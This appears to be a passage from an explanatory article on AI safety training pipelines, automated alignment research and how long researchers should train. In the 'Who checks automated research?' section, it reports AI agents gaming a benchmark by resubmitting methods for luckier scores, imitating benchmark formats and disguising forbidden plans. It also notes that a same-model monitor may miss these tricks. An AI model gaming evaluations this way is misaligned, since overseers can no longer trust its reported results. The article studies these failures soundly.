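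In another experiment, which was closer to real production work, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Both figures cover only the ten chosen failures, so they don't show that the resulting model was nearly as safe as the released one. None of the experiments tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

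These results complicate the best argument for teaching more people empirical safety research, which is that beginners can now learn to build a benchmark, train a model against it and check that the model's other abilities haven't suffered. The clearer a method and its test of success are, the easier the method is for an AI agent to use. Employers could therefore lose interest in teaching many people these methods soon after the methods become teachable.

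### Who checks automated research?

Automated research still needs checking. In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of this affected the reported methods, but the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it could have missed the same things the agents missed.

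AI agents' honest mistakes may be harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training rewards agents for work people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

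Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that many studies share. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Agents with the same training may make shared errors more likely, and a larger number of papers makes these errors harder to notice.

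Checking AI's work could therefore create jobs, but mainly for experienced people. Employers in the MATS interviews found that senior engineers noticed when AI-written code was poorly designed, while junior engineers often accepted it. If agents do the routine experiments that once taught beginners this judgment, AI safety could later run short of experienced staff, as Ross fears cybersecurity will.

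### Two years of training or six?

A MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, but learning to do research independently takes much longer. The epidemic officers' apprenticeship lasts two years, and a physics doctorate takes about six. Whether shorter or longer training is better for AI safety depends partly on how soon AI takes over the research.

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, between about the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. These dates are only informed guesses, as MATS hasn't formally checked the accuracy of its 2024 report on hiring needs. The table compares them with an assumed long forecast, in which AI takes over this work in 2047. Both trainees in the table start in January 2027.

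| When AI takes over the trainee's work | Useful years after two-year training | Useful years after six-year training |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2031 | 2 | 0 |
| January 2047 | 18 | 14 |

Under the long forecast, the six-year trainee works for 14 years and the two-year trainee for 18, so the longer training is better if it makes each year of work at least 29% more valuable (18 / 14 = 1.29). If 2031 and 2047 are equally likely, the two-year trainee can expect ten useful years and the six-year trainee seven, and the required gain rises to 43%. If 2031 has an 80% chance, it rises to 86%. A gain that large may be realistic if six years of training produces someone who can set a research direction and supervise others, and two years does not.

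The table leaves out two points in favor of longer training. Doctoral students do research before they graduate, so a six-year program doesn't delay all useful work by six years. AI may also take over routine experiments well before it can replace the people who judge them, in which case it would replace the trainee with longer training later. But shorter training lets people start sooner, and work done before 2031 may matter more than later work if the most dangerous systems arrive early.

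Someone who starts a six-year program in 2027 can leave after two years if AI is advancing quickly, provided the first two years teach skills an employer can use. A program that starts with coursework and leaves independent research until the end would lose that advantage.
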